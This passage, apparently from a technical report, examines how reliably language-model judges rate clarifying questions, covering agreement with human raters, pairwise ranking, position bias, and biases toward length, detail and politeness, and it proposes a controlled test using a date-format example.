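| Riedler and colleagues | Question and reply | Two people labelled whether the reply asked for clarification | Kappa of 0.78 and 0.80 |

The largest difference is between ranking systems and rating individual questions, because averaging cancels most of a judge's random errors. If GPT-4o's score for a single question were typically off by 3 points out of 10, the average over 500 questions would be off by about 3 / √500, or 0.13 points. The gap in usefulness between GPT-Temp and the human-written questions was 4.2 points. The two studies are therefore compatible, and the kappas from the Bing panes are the better guide for scoring individual questions.

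The items in AGENT-CQ also varied more in quality than the Bing panes. AGENT-CQ mixed sources of very different quality, while the panes all came from one search engine. Workers gave 77 percent of the panes a 4 or 5 for overall quality, which left little variation for a judge to match.

Panes also differ somewhat from free-text questions. The largest part of *MIMICS* (2020), the collection that MIMICS-Duo extends, includes 395,134 panes with the generic heading "select one to refine your search". Trained annotators who labelled a smaller set by hand did not rate question quality for panes with that heading, because there was no real question to rate. The quality of such a pane depends on its options. Judging their order requires knowing what most people who type the query want, and for a query such as "iphone screen repair" it isn't obvious whether an Apple store or a nearby service centre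 should come first. The low kappas for option order may therefore be weak evidence of how well a judge would rate a written question. Coverage and overall quality apply better to written questions, which can also miss the user's intended meaning.

Some of the disagreement must come from the human labels. Three workers are a small panel, and Tavakoli and Zamani do not report how often the workers agreed. If we assume that two such panels would correlate at 0.5, a judge that perfectly captured the workers' shared view would correlate with one panel at √0.5, or 0.71, at most. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.31 for overall quality would then correspond to about 0.43 with the shared view. Noise in the labels would explain part of the shortfall, but GPT-4o would still be a weak judge of individual panes.

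The kappas from 2025 may not apply to current models, which are far more capable than GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024. Somasekharan and colleagues found that newer judges came close to the expert at counting planted issues, but not at deciding whether an assistant had preserved the user's intent. In 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues also found a large gap between judges and people on subjective criteria. More capable models will probably be better at spotting that 03/04/2025 has two readings, but they still have to guess what a particular user meant, and so do the people they are compared with. A fair test of a 2026 judge would have it and several people score the same free-text questions on the same rubric, without the key, and report how much the people agreed with one another.

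## Comparing two questions side by side

GPT-4o graded Bing's clarification panes more harshly than crowd workers did. This matters less when a judge compares two questions, because being equally harsh towards both doesn't change which one it prefers. For a comparison, the judge and the human raters don't have to agree on what each score means.

In the date example, the prompt for a pairwise judge would contain the user's request, two candidate questions under neutral labels, the criteria for choosing, and an instruction to reply "first", "second" or "tie". Zheng and colleagues see two further advantages of pairwise comparison over grading. Grades may not reflect a small difference between two candidates, and they are likely to shift more than comparisons when the judge changes.

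The tie option matters because people often have no preference. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues showed annotators pairs of clarification conversations with their final answers, and the annotators called the answers equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons. A judge that always named a winner could have agreed with them on at most 57.

### Turning wins into a ranking

The simplest ranking orders systems by the share of comparisons they win. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, use a common refinement, the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item *i* a strength *θᵢ* and assumes that

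*P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))*.

If system X beats system Y in 80 percent of comparisons, the gap between their strengths is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. If Y also beats Z in 80 percent of comparisons, the gap between X and Z is 2.77, and X should beat Z 94 percent of the time. An evaluator can therefore place X and Z in one ranking without comparing them directly.

Comparing every pair takes many more verdicts as the number of systems grows. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, so judging their questions on 100 requests, in both orders, takes 38,000 verdicts, compared with 2,000 for grading the same questions one at a time.

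### Two poor questions still produce a winner

Suppose the judge has to choose between Question B, which asks about the new column's name, position and backup, and Question C, "Could you give more details?" Neither asks for the date order, as it should. A judge that favored specific questions would choose B, while one that considered the likely replies might choose C, because some users would mention the date order. Either choice is defensible, but a developer could not tell from it that the winning question has this flaw.

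A tie is just as uninformative, since it can mean that both questions are good or that both are bad.

| Comparison | Reasonable verdict | On-target questions in the pair |
|---|---|---|
| A ("Are these day-first or month-first?") against B | A wins | 1 |
| B against C | Depends on the criteria | 0 |
| A against "Is 03/04/2025 the third of April or the fourth of March?" | Tie | 2 |
| "Should the new column be bold?" against "Should the new column be italic?" | Tie | 0 |

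A Bradley–Terry ranking has the same limitation because its predictions depend only on the gaps between strengths. Adding 5 to every strength leaves the predictions unchanged, so three systems that never ask an on-target question can get the same strengths as three that always do. An evaluator can avoid this by first labelling each question as on or off target and comparing only the on-target ones, or by letting the judge answer "neither is acceptable".

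### When the order decides the verdict

Position bias is a tendency to prefer the first or the second candidate because of its position, regardless of its content. Evaluators test for it by running each comparison twice with the candidates swapped. A stable judge picks the same question both times or calls a tie both times.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues ran this test on pairs of similar answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same prompts. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65.0 percent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2 percent and Claude v1 in 23.8 percent. The labels caused part of Claude's inconsistency. It favoured the first answer in 75.0 percent of cases under the default prompt, but in 11.2 percent after the researchers renamed the two assistants.

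Newer judges have the same problem to varying degrees. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested for it on 1,120 pairs of answers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) used long texts, and *LLMAdBench* (2026) used chatbot replies that contain advertising. Brocai and Becker used excerpts from school texts and student essays.

| Judge | Material | Verdicts that changed with the order |
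|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Answers | 25.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Answers | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | Long texts | 78.7% |
| Eight judges, average | Replies with advertising | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | School texts | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Student essays | 27% |

The studies count ties differently, so small gaps between these rates mean little. Several of the judges are small or low-cost models, so a leading model of 2026 might do better. None of the studies tested clarifying questions.

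Some verdicts would change when the order is swapped even without position bias, because a judge can give different answers to an identical prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) therefore measures how often verdicts change over repeated runs with the order fixed. A judge that chose Question A over Question B nine times in ten, whatever the order, would change its verdict in 18 percent of swaps (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). These changes would favour the first and second positions about equally.

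GPT-5.4 mini's inconsistent verdicts, by contrast, mostly favoured one position, but which one depended on the material. On the school texts, 97 percent favoured the first text, while on the essays 97 percent favoured the second. A correction based on one kind of material could therefore make the bias worse on another. The strength of the bias also differs between models. On a set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs where the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's choice. Claude chose the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs, with a milder split of 68 to 38.

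Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the judge prefers the same candidate in both orders, and otherwise record a tie. They also describe assigning the positions at random and judging each pair once, which halves the number of judgements. Over many comparisons, this stops position bias from favouring one system, but it doesn't correct individual verdicts. A judge that always chose the first question would give every system a win rate of about 50 percent.

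Frequent changes of verdict do not necessarily ruin a ranking. Brocai and Becker found that the changes were concentrated among texts that people had rated as similar. On the school texts, GPT-5.4 mini kept its verdict for 96 percent of the pairs that were furthest apart in the human ratings, but for only 66 percent of the closest pairs. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, kept its verdict on just 22 percent of all pairs, yet its ranking correlated with the human one at 0.68. GPT-5.4 nano kept its verdict on 78 percent, and its correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.69.

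Across six models and two datasets, consistency on the furthest pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of a judge's ranking, compared with 0.25 for the closest pairs. There are only 12 data points, but they suggest that a swap test for clarifying questions would work better with pairs that are far apart. Questions A and B are far apart for anyone who has noticed the problem with the dates, so a judge that reverses its preference when they are swapped has probably missed that problem. A reversal between two good wordings of Question A would matter much less.

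A judge can also pass the swap test while being wrong, for example by choosing B over A in both orders because B is longer and more polite.

### GPT-5 and people compare whole replies

*CLAIM* uses pairwise judging to evaluate a system of the same name, which either answers a query directly or asks a clarifying question. GPT-5 compared the system's replies with those of other models. Three experts and a group of general users followed the same procedure, each evaluating 100 randomly sampled cases per comparison model from two test sets, IN3 and CLAMBER.

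In the paper's charts of wins, ties and losses, people preferred CLAIM more often than its rival in most match-ups, and GPT-5's verdicts showed the same trend. The advantage was clearest over smaller models without special training and over reasoning models. It was narrower against stronger models such as DeepSeek-V3, where people recorded more ties because both replies often seemed similarly useful.

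This is agreement between overall results. The paper does not report how often GPT-5 and a person gave the same verdict on the same case, and readers cannot work that out from the totals. Suppose GPT-5 and the experts each recorded 50 wins, 30 ties and 20 losses for CLAIM. They could have agreed on all 100 cases, or on none if all of GPT-5's wins fell on cases that the experts called ties or losses. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would agree on about 38 percent of cases (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). The paper also does not mention swapping the order of the replies.

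Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found 41 matches in 57 comparisons (95 percent interval 59 to 82 percent). This is the closest figure for individual cases, but their judge scored final answers rather than questions.

GPT-5 compared whole replies, so a win for CLAIM doesn't necessarily mean it asked a better question. Half of the queries in CLAMBER don't need clarification, and CLAIM could win on those by answering when its rival asked an unnecessary question. On the other queries, it could win by asking a question when its rival guessed what the user meant.

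The paper scores deciding whether to ask separately from choosing what to ask about. On CLAMBER, CLAIM was right about whether to ask 65.2 percent of the time, compared with 58.2 percent for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. When the systems did ask, another language model checked whether they had asked about the annotated kind of missing information, and CLAIM's lead was much smaller, at 63.7 to 61.3 percent. Restricting the pairwise comparison to cases where both systems asked a question would have kept the two abilities separate.

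### Pairs that differ in one quality

An evaluator can learn more from comparing two questions if they differ in only one way. In *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions*, Li, Mun and colleagues (2025) built such pairs for ALFA, their method for training models to ask better medical questions.

The original questions were ones that people had asked patients on r/AskDocs, an online health forum. The language model Llama 3.1 405B rewrote each question to vary six qualities, one at a time. Clarity, focus and answerability apply to any subject. The other three are medical accuracy, relevance to the diagnosis, and avoiding leading wording that could bias the diagnosis. For each quality, the model wrote one version that was better in that respect and one that was worse, with instructions to keep everything else the same. Together with the original, these versions gave three pairs per quality.

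A less clear version of Question A might be "Which way round are they?" A less relevant version might be "Is this column on the left or the right?", which is as clear as the original but asks about something that does not affect the conversion.

GPT-4o then checked the pairs by ranking the three versions on the quality in question. Its prompt included the final diagnosis and the conclusion of the case. The researchers discarded the 13.9 percent of pairs for which GPT-4o's ranking did not match the intended direction.

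| Quality varied | Better against worse | Better against original | Original against worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 85.8% kept | 73.4% kept | 70.3% kept |
| Focus | 92.0% kept | 72.8% kept | 75.3% kept |
| Relevance to the diagnosis | 99.2% kept | 73.0% kept | 91.2% kept |
| All six qualities | 96.0% kept | 83.8% kept | 78.6% kept |

As expected, GPT-4o recognised the intended direction most reliably when it compared the two extremes. Overall, it recognised it least often for clarity, although a judge can assess clarity without knowing the diagnosis. Either Llama often failed to change the clarity as intended or GPT-4o failed to notice the change, and the check does not show which.

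No person verified the pairs, and Li and colleagues recommend that future work add human checks. GPT-4o checked only whether the intended quality had changed, not whether the others had stayed the same, and they may not have. For example, the instructions for varying clarity advise replacing "lately" with a specific period such as "in the past week", which makes a question more specific as well as clearer. A judge that preferred the new version could be responding to either change.

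The same study used GPT-4o to compare questions from the finished systems with those of an untrained model, varying the order of the questions. Medical workers separately ranked five questions for each of 100 cases. Across systems, GPT-4o's win rates and the medical workers' had a correlation of 0.99. But three of the four trained systems in the human study had nearly identical GPT-4o win rates of about 65 percent, and the fourth had 98 percent. The correlation therefore depends heavily on one system that both GPT-4o and the medical workers strongly preferred.

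Even for that system, the win rates from GPT-4o and the medical workers differed. GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's question in about one comparison in 50, while the system's 86.3 percent win rate among medical workers implies that they preferred the untrained model's question in about one in seven. The study does not report how often GPT-4o and a medical worker preferred the same question. Some workers also said that "none of the questions were good" for a case, or that all were acceptable, and a ranking cannot record either judgment.

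### Telling evaluators what the user meant

A pairwise judge that sees only an ambiguous request has to guess who the user is. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested how much this affects verdicts on chatbot answers. For each of 1,881 underspecified queries, they had language models write roughly nine follow-up questions with possible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", a follow-up might be "Do you have high blood pressure?", with the answer "yes".

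People and language-model judges compared answers under three conditions. In the first, nobody saw the follow-ups. In the second, only the evaluators saw them, and in the third, the systems writing the answers did too. Agreement here means the share of verdicts that match the majority verdict on the same case, excluding ties.

| Evaluators | Systems compared | No follow-ups | Evaluators see them | Systems and evaluators see them |
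|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| People | Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Judges | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 78.3% | 74.5% |
| Judges | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0% | 74.6% | 74.9% |
| Judges | Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 73.2% | 81.0% | 75.9% |

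Agreement among the judges rose by roughly 3 to 11 points, and every increase was statistically significant. Agreement among people rose by about 3 to 9 points, but only the largest increase was significant.

The follow-ups also changed which system the judges preferred. Without them, the judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53 percent to 39. When only the judges saw the follow-ups, they preferred GPT-4o by 54 percent to 46. The systems wrote their answers without the follow-ups in both cases, so the reversal came from showing the follow-ups to the judges.

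In the second condition, where only the evaluators saw the follow-ups, the judges' preferred system changed in all three match-ups, while the people's stayed the same. This reduced the number of match-ups in which the judges and the people preferred the same system from two to one. They agreed on all three once the systems had the follow-ups too. The human verdicts cover only 100 cases per match-up, so some of the human leads are uncertain. Still, the judges clearly agreed more with one another in the second condition, but no more with the people.

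Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the language-model judges mechanically check whether an answer meets each stated preference, while people more often decide that both answers are good enough. In the third condition, people declared ties in 14 to 20 percent of cases, while the judges did so in fewer than 1 percent.

The study evaluated answers, but the same problem arises with clarifying questions. Judges who see only the request may picture different users and so prefer different questions. Telling them that the request left out the date order would remove that source of disagreement.

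However, the information has to be about what the user left out. Malaviya and colleagues used plausible invented follow-ups, which suits a test of how well systems adapt to different users. If an evaluator invented follow-ups for the date request and they happened to cover the new column's name and position, several judges could wrongly agree that Question B was better. An answer key taken from the original request, or from the user, makes that mistake much less likely.

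## Preferences for longer, more specific and more polite questions

Question A is "Are these day-first or month-first?" Question B, about the new column's name, position and backup, is longer, more detailed and more polite. A judge that prefers B could be responding to any of those three features.

Length, detail and courtesy can all improve a question, so a preference for them is a bias only when the judge gives them more weight than the criteria or the user's needs justify. Most experiments on these preferences tested judges of answers. The same methods apply to clarifying questions, but the results may differ because an answer can run to several paragraphs and often has a known correct version, while a clarifying question is usually a sentence or two.

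### Changing the style and counting changed verdicts

The usual test is to rewrite a text in a different style, keep its content the same and count how many verdicts change. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) automated this method. For each of 500 maths and science problems, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a better and a worse answer, both meant to be correct. The judge compared the two answers. A language model then rewrote one to be longer or more emotional, and the judge compared them again.

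To exclude verdicts that would have changed by chance, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, also send each original prompt twice and subtract one rate from the other:

*excess = share of verdicts that survive a repeat − share that survive the rewrite*.

If a judge changes 2 of 100 verdicts when the prompt is repeated and 12 of 100 when one answer is longer, the excess is 10 changed verdicts per 100.

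A complete test for length bias needs two versions, one with each candidate question lengthened. Suppose a judge correctly chooses Question A over Question B. Lengthening B can expose a bias toward longer questions, because the judge may switch to B. A judge biased against longer questions would still choose A and appear unbiased, but lengthening A would expose that bias.

Rewriting can also change quality by accident. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) warns that lengthening a text without adding information may still alter its fluency or style. For this reason, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) includes a human check, which found that its changes to length and tone did not measurably affect people's judgments of answer quality.

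Human ratings also show how much of a judge's preference is excessive. *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026) compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type. On 30 pairs of answers, four of the five judges chose markdown 73 to 97 percent of the time. Two human raters chose it 57 percent of the time on average, so those four judges' excess preference was 17 to 40 percentage points.

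### Length

A long question can mislead a judge by looking thorough. Each extra sentence gives the judge more relevant material, even if the question never asks about the target ambiguity.

Extra words can also help the user. "Is 03/04/2025 the third of April or the fourth of March?" has eleven words, compared with five in Question A, but a user who doesn't know the term "day-first" will find it easier to answer. Similarly, long answers may succeed partly because their extra words are useful. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes the research behind AdapAlpaca, a benchmark that matches answers for length. That research attributed longer answers' wins mainly to the extra information they contained.

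Early judges rewarded some kinds of padding. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 chatbot answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and inserted the new list above the old one, so a list of five items became ten. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3 percent), and GPT-4 did so in 2 (8.7 percent). All three judges correctly called a tie when two answers were identical, but Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 usually failed to penalise repetition in different words.

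The 2024 tests found smaller effects. When Ye and colleagues lengthened the worse answer, six judges gave the same verdict 88 to 98 percent of the time. After subtracting the rate at which verdicts changed when the same prompt was repeated, padding changed about 2 percent of verdicts for GPT-4o and 11 percent for Qwen2 72B, an open model. Some judges favoured longer answers, while others penalised very wordy ones.

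Some of those figures may be too low. Lukassen and colleagues point out that the released data always put the better answer first, which would help a judge that favours the first answer keep its original verdict. When they shuffled the order, GPT-3.5 Turbo kept 81 percent of its verdicts, compared with 90 percent in the 2024 study. Other settings also differed, so the order may not account for the whole gap.

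In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had judges score answers one at a time from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the original answers an average of 9.12 and the wordier versions 8.78, a small penalty for length.

That penalty is hard to interpret because of how Gao and colleagues selected the rewritten answers. They kept a rewritten answer only if GPT-4o scored it at least 9, and otherwise sent it back for revision. This would have removed the versions that GPT-4o scored lowest. Since the final average was below 9, GPT-4o must have given some of the answers a lower score the second time.

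In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge is less swayed by padding if it reasons in writing before giving a verdict. They lengthened the answer the judge was supposed to reject. Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, had a consistency of 73.9 percent without reasoning and 83.5 percent with it.

Most of that gain may reflect steadier judging in general. In another test, Jayarao and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence about one of the assistants. Consistency, averaged over the same two task categories, was then 84.3 percent without reasoning and 92.8 percent with it. Padding therefore lowered consistency by about 10 points more than the irrelevant sentence did without reasoning, and by 9 points more with it. If the items in the two tests were similar, reasoning did little to reduce the additional effect of padding.

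By October 2026, leading judges were more likely to penalize padding than reward it. Lukassen and colleagues padded the worse answer in one test and the better answer in another. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often each judge chose the answer once it was padded.

| Judge | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 |
| GPT-4o | +2 | −4 |
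| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 |

The first column could not have shown a strong dislike of padding in the five newer judges. They had already chosen the better answer in 94 to 98 percent of cases, so there were few verdicts for the worse answer that could change.

The newer judges' reaction may be partly justified. The better answers were supposed to be clearer than the worse ones, and repetition makes an answer less clear. The prompt told the judges to ignore length, but not repetition. Lukassen and colleagues did not have people compare the padded answers, so their results don't show how many of the changed verdicts were mistakes.

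They also tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. They counted a judge as biased if the whole 95 percent interval for its excess was above 5 verdicts per 100. Three of the eight were biased when the better answer was longer. One was biased when the worse answer was longer, because it tended to reward the padding.

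Reward models, which score responses and are often used to train other models, also differ in whether they favour longer or shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on solutions to school maths problems. AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the correct solution 81.2 percent of the time when it was the concise one and 56.2 percent when it was the verbose one. Three other models also did better when the correct solution was concise, but DeBERTa, an older model, chose it 49.5 percent of the time when it was concise and 83.7 percent when it was verbose.

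*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) summarises a judge's length preference by subtracting its accuracy when the better answer is shorter from its accuracy when the better answer is longer. By this measure, AllenAI-Llama-8B would score −25.0 and DeBERTa +34.2. Because judges can differ in this way, an evaluator cannot assume that a new judge favours long questions, or that a correction for one judge will suit another.

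### Specificity

A judge could give a high score to the question about making the new column exactly 12 characters wide because the exact number suggests that the system understands the task.

Detail improves a clarifying question when it separates the possible readings, because the user's answer is then more informative. For example, asking whether 03/04/2025 means 3 April or 4 March shows the user what is ambiguous, while "Is there anything I should know about the dates?" leaves the user to find the problem.

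*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* uses the term *concreteness bias* when a judge prefers answers with specific details, such as numbers, technical terms and references to authorities, without considering whether those details are correct. A clarifying question often makes no factual claim, so the equivalent mistake is to reward details without checking whether they are relevant to the missing information.

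Such a bias can be hard to see in ordinary test data, where the more informative answer is often the correct one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* examined judges of answers about images. In one dataset, the more informative answer was wrong in 32 percent of pairs. The judges were right more than 65 percent of the time, but always choosing the more informative answer would have been right 68 percent of the time. When the researchers balanced the data so that the more informative answer was wrong in half the pairs, the judges did only slightly better than guessing.

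The same thing could happen with clarifying questions. If 80 percent of the on-target questions in a test set are detailed and 80 percent of the off-target ones are generic, a judge that relies only on detail will label 80 percent correctly. Its accuracy would fall to 50 percent on a set where detail and relevance were unrelated.

Other tests on answers found little or no reward for extra detail. Gao and colleagues report that adding context, examples or decorative language to answers had minimal impact on scores. Lukassen and colleagues added invented references to answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the worse answer 12 points more often when it had the reference, and the better answer 6 points more often when it did. The five judges from 2026 chose the answer with the reference 14 to 39 points less often.

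Some of the invented references were implausible, so the newer judges may have been right to discount them. Clarifying questions are more likely to contain accurate but irrelevant details, like the column width, than invented references, and this result does not show how the judges would treat such details.

### Politeness

A judge could let Question B's opening thanks raise its opinion of the whole question, including its relevance.

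Courtesy matters more when a question is sensitive. Suppose an assistant needs to know a user's income to check whether they qualify for a heating grant. It could ask "What do you earn?" or "The grant depends on household income. Would you mind telling me roughly what yours is?" Both questions request the same fact, but more users may be willing to answer the second. A judge of overall quality can reasonably reward that, but a judge deciding only whether the question is relevant should rate the two the same.

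The most closely related large experiments changed the emotional tone of answers rather than their politeness. Ye and colleagues rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. Their six judges kept 65 to 80 percent of their verdicts after the rewrites, compared with 97 percent or more when the prompt was unchanged. Accuracy usually fell when the better answer was made emotional and rose when the worse one was, so the judges generally preferred neutral language. Cheerful rewrites had the smallest effect and fearful ones the largest.

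Judges from 2026 reacted just as strongly. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the five newer judges chose the better answer 55 to 77 percentage points less often when it was made emotional. Making the worse answer emotional lowered its share by only 1 to 4 points, again because the judges rarely chose it anyway. All eight typed decision models were biased on this test, and a typical model's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 percent when the better answer was emotional.

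The rewritten answers may also have been less clear. Some rewrites changed almost every LLM judge's verdict and others changed almost none, and differences between rewrites explained about 90 percent of the variation in whether judges changed their verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that only rewrites of equal clarity could isolate the effect of tone.

Emotion is also different from politeness. In one of the angry rewrites, the questioner asks the user whether everything has to be spelled out, and many users would agree with a judge that marked it down for rudeness. "Could you please tell me" is polite without being emotional. The results therefore give no reason to expect judges to reward strong feeling, but they don't show whether "please" and "thank you" raise a question's score.

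Gao and colleagues include politeness in their definition of tone bias, but the definition also covers emotional, agreeable and empathetic language, so a change in score would not show how much politeness contributed.

### Whether the AGENT-CQ rankings follow length

AGENT-CQ provides data on clarifying questions themselves, although it did not vary their style experimentally. Siro and colleagues measured the length and reading difficulty of the questions from each of their five sources. They expressed reading difficulty as the US school grade needed to read the text, so 14th grade corresponds to college.

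| Source | Average words | Standard deviation | Reading grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Facet | 23.5 | 5.0 | 14th |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0 | 9.3 | 9th |
| GPT-Temp | 15.7 | 3.3 | 9th |
| GPT-Baseline | 10.7 | 2.2 | 7th |
| People | 9.7 | 2.5 | 5th |

The rankings partly follow length. Both the judge and the crowd workers ranked the human-written questions last, and these were also the shortest. The strict version of the judge ranked the sources from longest to shortest, except that it put GPT-Temp above Llama, so its ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.9 with length.

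But length does not explain why GPT-Temp ranked first overall, since its questions were of medium length. They averaged five words more than GPT-Baseline's and scored 3.8 points higher for usefulness, but GPT-Facet's questions were another eight words longer and scored lower on most criteria.

These data show only a correlation because the sources also differed in their models, their prompts, how their questions were selected and how often they offered a choice of answers. Listing choices makes a question longer and can make it more useful, so the judge could have given these questions higher scores for the choices rather than the length.

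The correlation is also weak evidence because it covers only five sources. Five of the 120 possible rankings would match the order by length at least as closely as the strict judge's ranking did, and the two other versions of the judge ranked the sources differently.

Siro and colleagues' data could support a better comparison, between questions from the same source. Llama's questions would be the most informative because their length varies most. If its longer questions scored higher than its shorter ones for the same query, differences between models could not be the reason. The longer questions might still be better, however, so only a test that deliberately varies length could show whether length itself raises scores.

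### How a style preference can reverse a ranking

Suppose a terse system and a wordy system each ask 100 questions, and the judge passes too many long ones. The terse system asks 60 on-target questions and the wordy system asks 50. The judge passes 90 percent of the on-target questions from both systems, but it also passes 10 percent of the terse system's off-target questions and 50 percent of the wordy system's.

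| | Terse system | Wordy system |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on target | 60 | 50 |
| On-target questions passed | 54 | 45 |
| Off-target questions wrongly passed | 4 | 25 |
| Total the judge reports as on target | 58 | 70 |

The wordy system is 10 points worse, but the judge scores it 12 points higher. Adding more questions would only make the estimate of this wrong difference more precise. With these numbers, the ranking reverses when the judge passes more than 26 percent of the wordy system's misses (45 + 0.26 × 50 = 58).

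The usual agreement statistics may not reveal the problem. If the evaluator pools all 200 questions, the judge agrees with the human labels 80 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.59. Calculated separately, agreement is 90 percent for one system and 70 percent for the other, and this difference would at least alert the evaluator. Human labels for a sample from each system would also allow a statistical correction.

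A judge biased against length can cause the opposite reversal. Suppose the wordy system is better, with 60 of its 100 questions on target against the terse system's 50, and the judge passes 10 percent of both systems' misses. If the judge also passes 90 percent of the terse system's on-target questions but only 70 percent of the wordy system's, it passes 50 questions from the terse system (45 + 5) and 46 from the wordy one (42 + 4). Given how the 2026 judges treated padded answers, evaluators should look for this error as well.

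### A controlled test for clarifying questions

A suitable test would independently vary whether a question is on target and whether its wording is short or long, plain or polite, and generic or detailed. With four features that each take two values, each request needs 16 versions of a question. For the date example, an evaluator could start with four questions of eleven words each.

| | Generic | Detailed |
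|---|---|---|
| On target | "What date format does the original column in this file use?" | "Does 03/04/2025 in the column mean 3 April or 4 March?" |
| Off target | "What column layout should the converted version of this file use?" | "Should the new date_iso column be 10 or 12 characters wide?" |

Politeness usually adds words, so the evaluator has to separate its effect from that of length. The polite versions could open with "Thank you for sending this over to me" and the plain ones with "This question is about the file you sent", both eight words long. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) similarly controls for length when it tests other preferences in the judging of answers.

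The long versions would add about 25 words that only restate the request, such as a reminder that the user wants each date in YYYY-MM-DD format. The added text must not mention the order of day and month in the original column, because that could turn an off-target question into an on-target one.

Before the judge sees the 16 versions, people should confirm which ones are on target and rate how clear and easy to answer each one is. In this example, the detailed questions also offer a choice while the generic ones are open, so the test would measure those two features together. Separating them requires some detailed questions that are open and some generic ones that offer a choice.

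The judge would then label each version as on or off target, without seeing the others. Sending every prompt twice would show how often its verdict changes by chance. With 100 requests, this would take 3,200 verdicts (100 × 16 × 2).

The evaluator should calculate the effect of length separately for off-target and on-target questions:

*effect on misses = share of long misses passed − share of short misses passed*

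*effect on hits = share of long hits passed − share of short hits passed*.

In the first ranking example, the effect would be 50 − 10 = 40 points on misses and 0 on hits. In the second, it would be 0 on misses and 70 − 90 = −20 points on hits. Averaging over all the questions would hide the difference between these two faults. The same calculation works for politeness and detail, and the 16 versions also show whether combining length, politeness and detail misleads the judge more than the separate effects would suggest.

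The 16 versions of a request are not independent, because a judge that misunderstands the request may get them all wrong. The evaluator should therefore calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole requests, much as Lukassen and colleagues resample whole items. Adding requests on new subjects would narrow the intervals more than adding wordings of the same request.

Repeating the test with an answer key would show whether knowing the missing detail makes the judge less sensitive to style. When the judge is asked to rate overall quality, style can legitimately affect the score, so the evaluator would count as bias only the difference between the judge's change in score and the change in human ratings of the same questions.

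In pairwise judging, the most demanding comparison matches a short, plain, generic question that is on target with a long, polite, detailed one that is not. The evaluator should also run the reverse, where only the elaborate question is on target, and show the judge each pair in both orders. A judge that rewards elaborate questions would tend to fail the first comparison, and one that penalizes them would tend to fail the second.

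## Whether highly rated questions obtain useful answers

Human labels can expose a judge's bias only if the raters don't share it. In the date example, a rater who doesn't notice that 03/04/2025 can be read two ways may prefer Question B, about the new column's name, position and backup, to Question A, "Are these day-first or month-first?" A judge that also prefers B would agree with that rater, but the converted column could still contain the wrong dates. Outcome scoring would catch this mistake because it checks the converted column.

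### Completing the task with and without the answer

In outcome scoring, the evaluator puts the question to a real or simulated user, has a system complete the task once with the reply and once without it, and compares the results. Toles, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, write the benefit as

*Δr = R(x + f) − R(x)*,

where *x* is the incomplete request, *f* is the reply and *R* is the score for the finished task.

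Suppose a system assumes month-first dates unless told otherwise, and a correct column scores 1. If the user writes the day first, Question A raises the score from 0 to 1 and Question B leaves it at 0. If the user writes the month first, the column is already correct, so neither question raises the score. A single outcome can therefore make a good question look useless. Averaged over equal numbers of both kinds of user, Question A raises the score by 0.5 and Question B by 0.

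To test a judge this way, an evaluator would have it score several questions for each request and then check whether the higher-scored questions bring larger gains.

### Recovering a deleted fact

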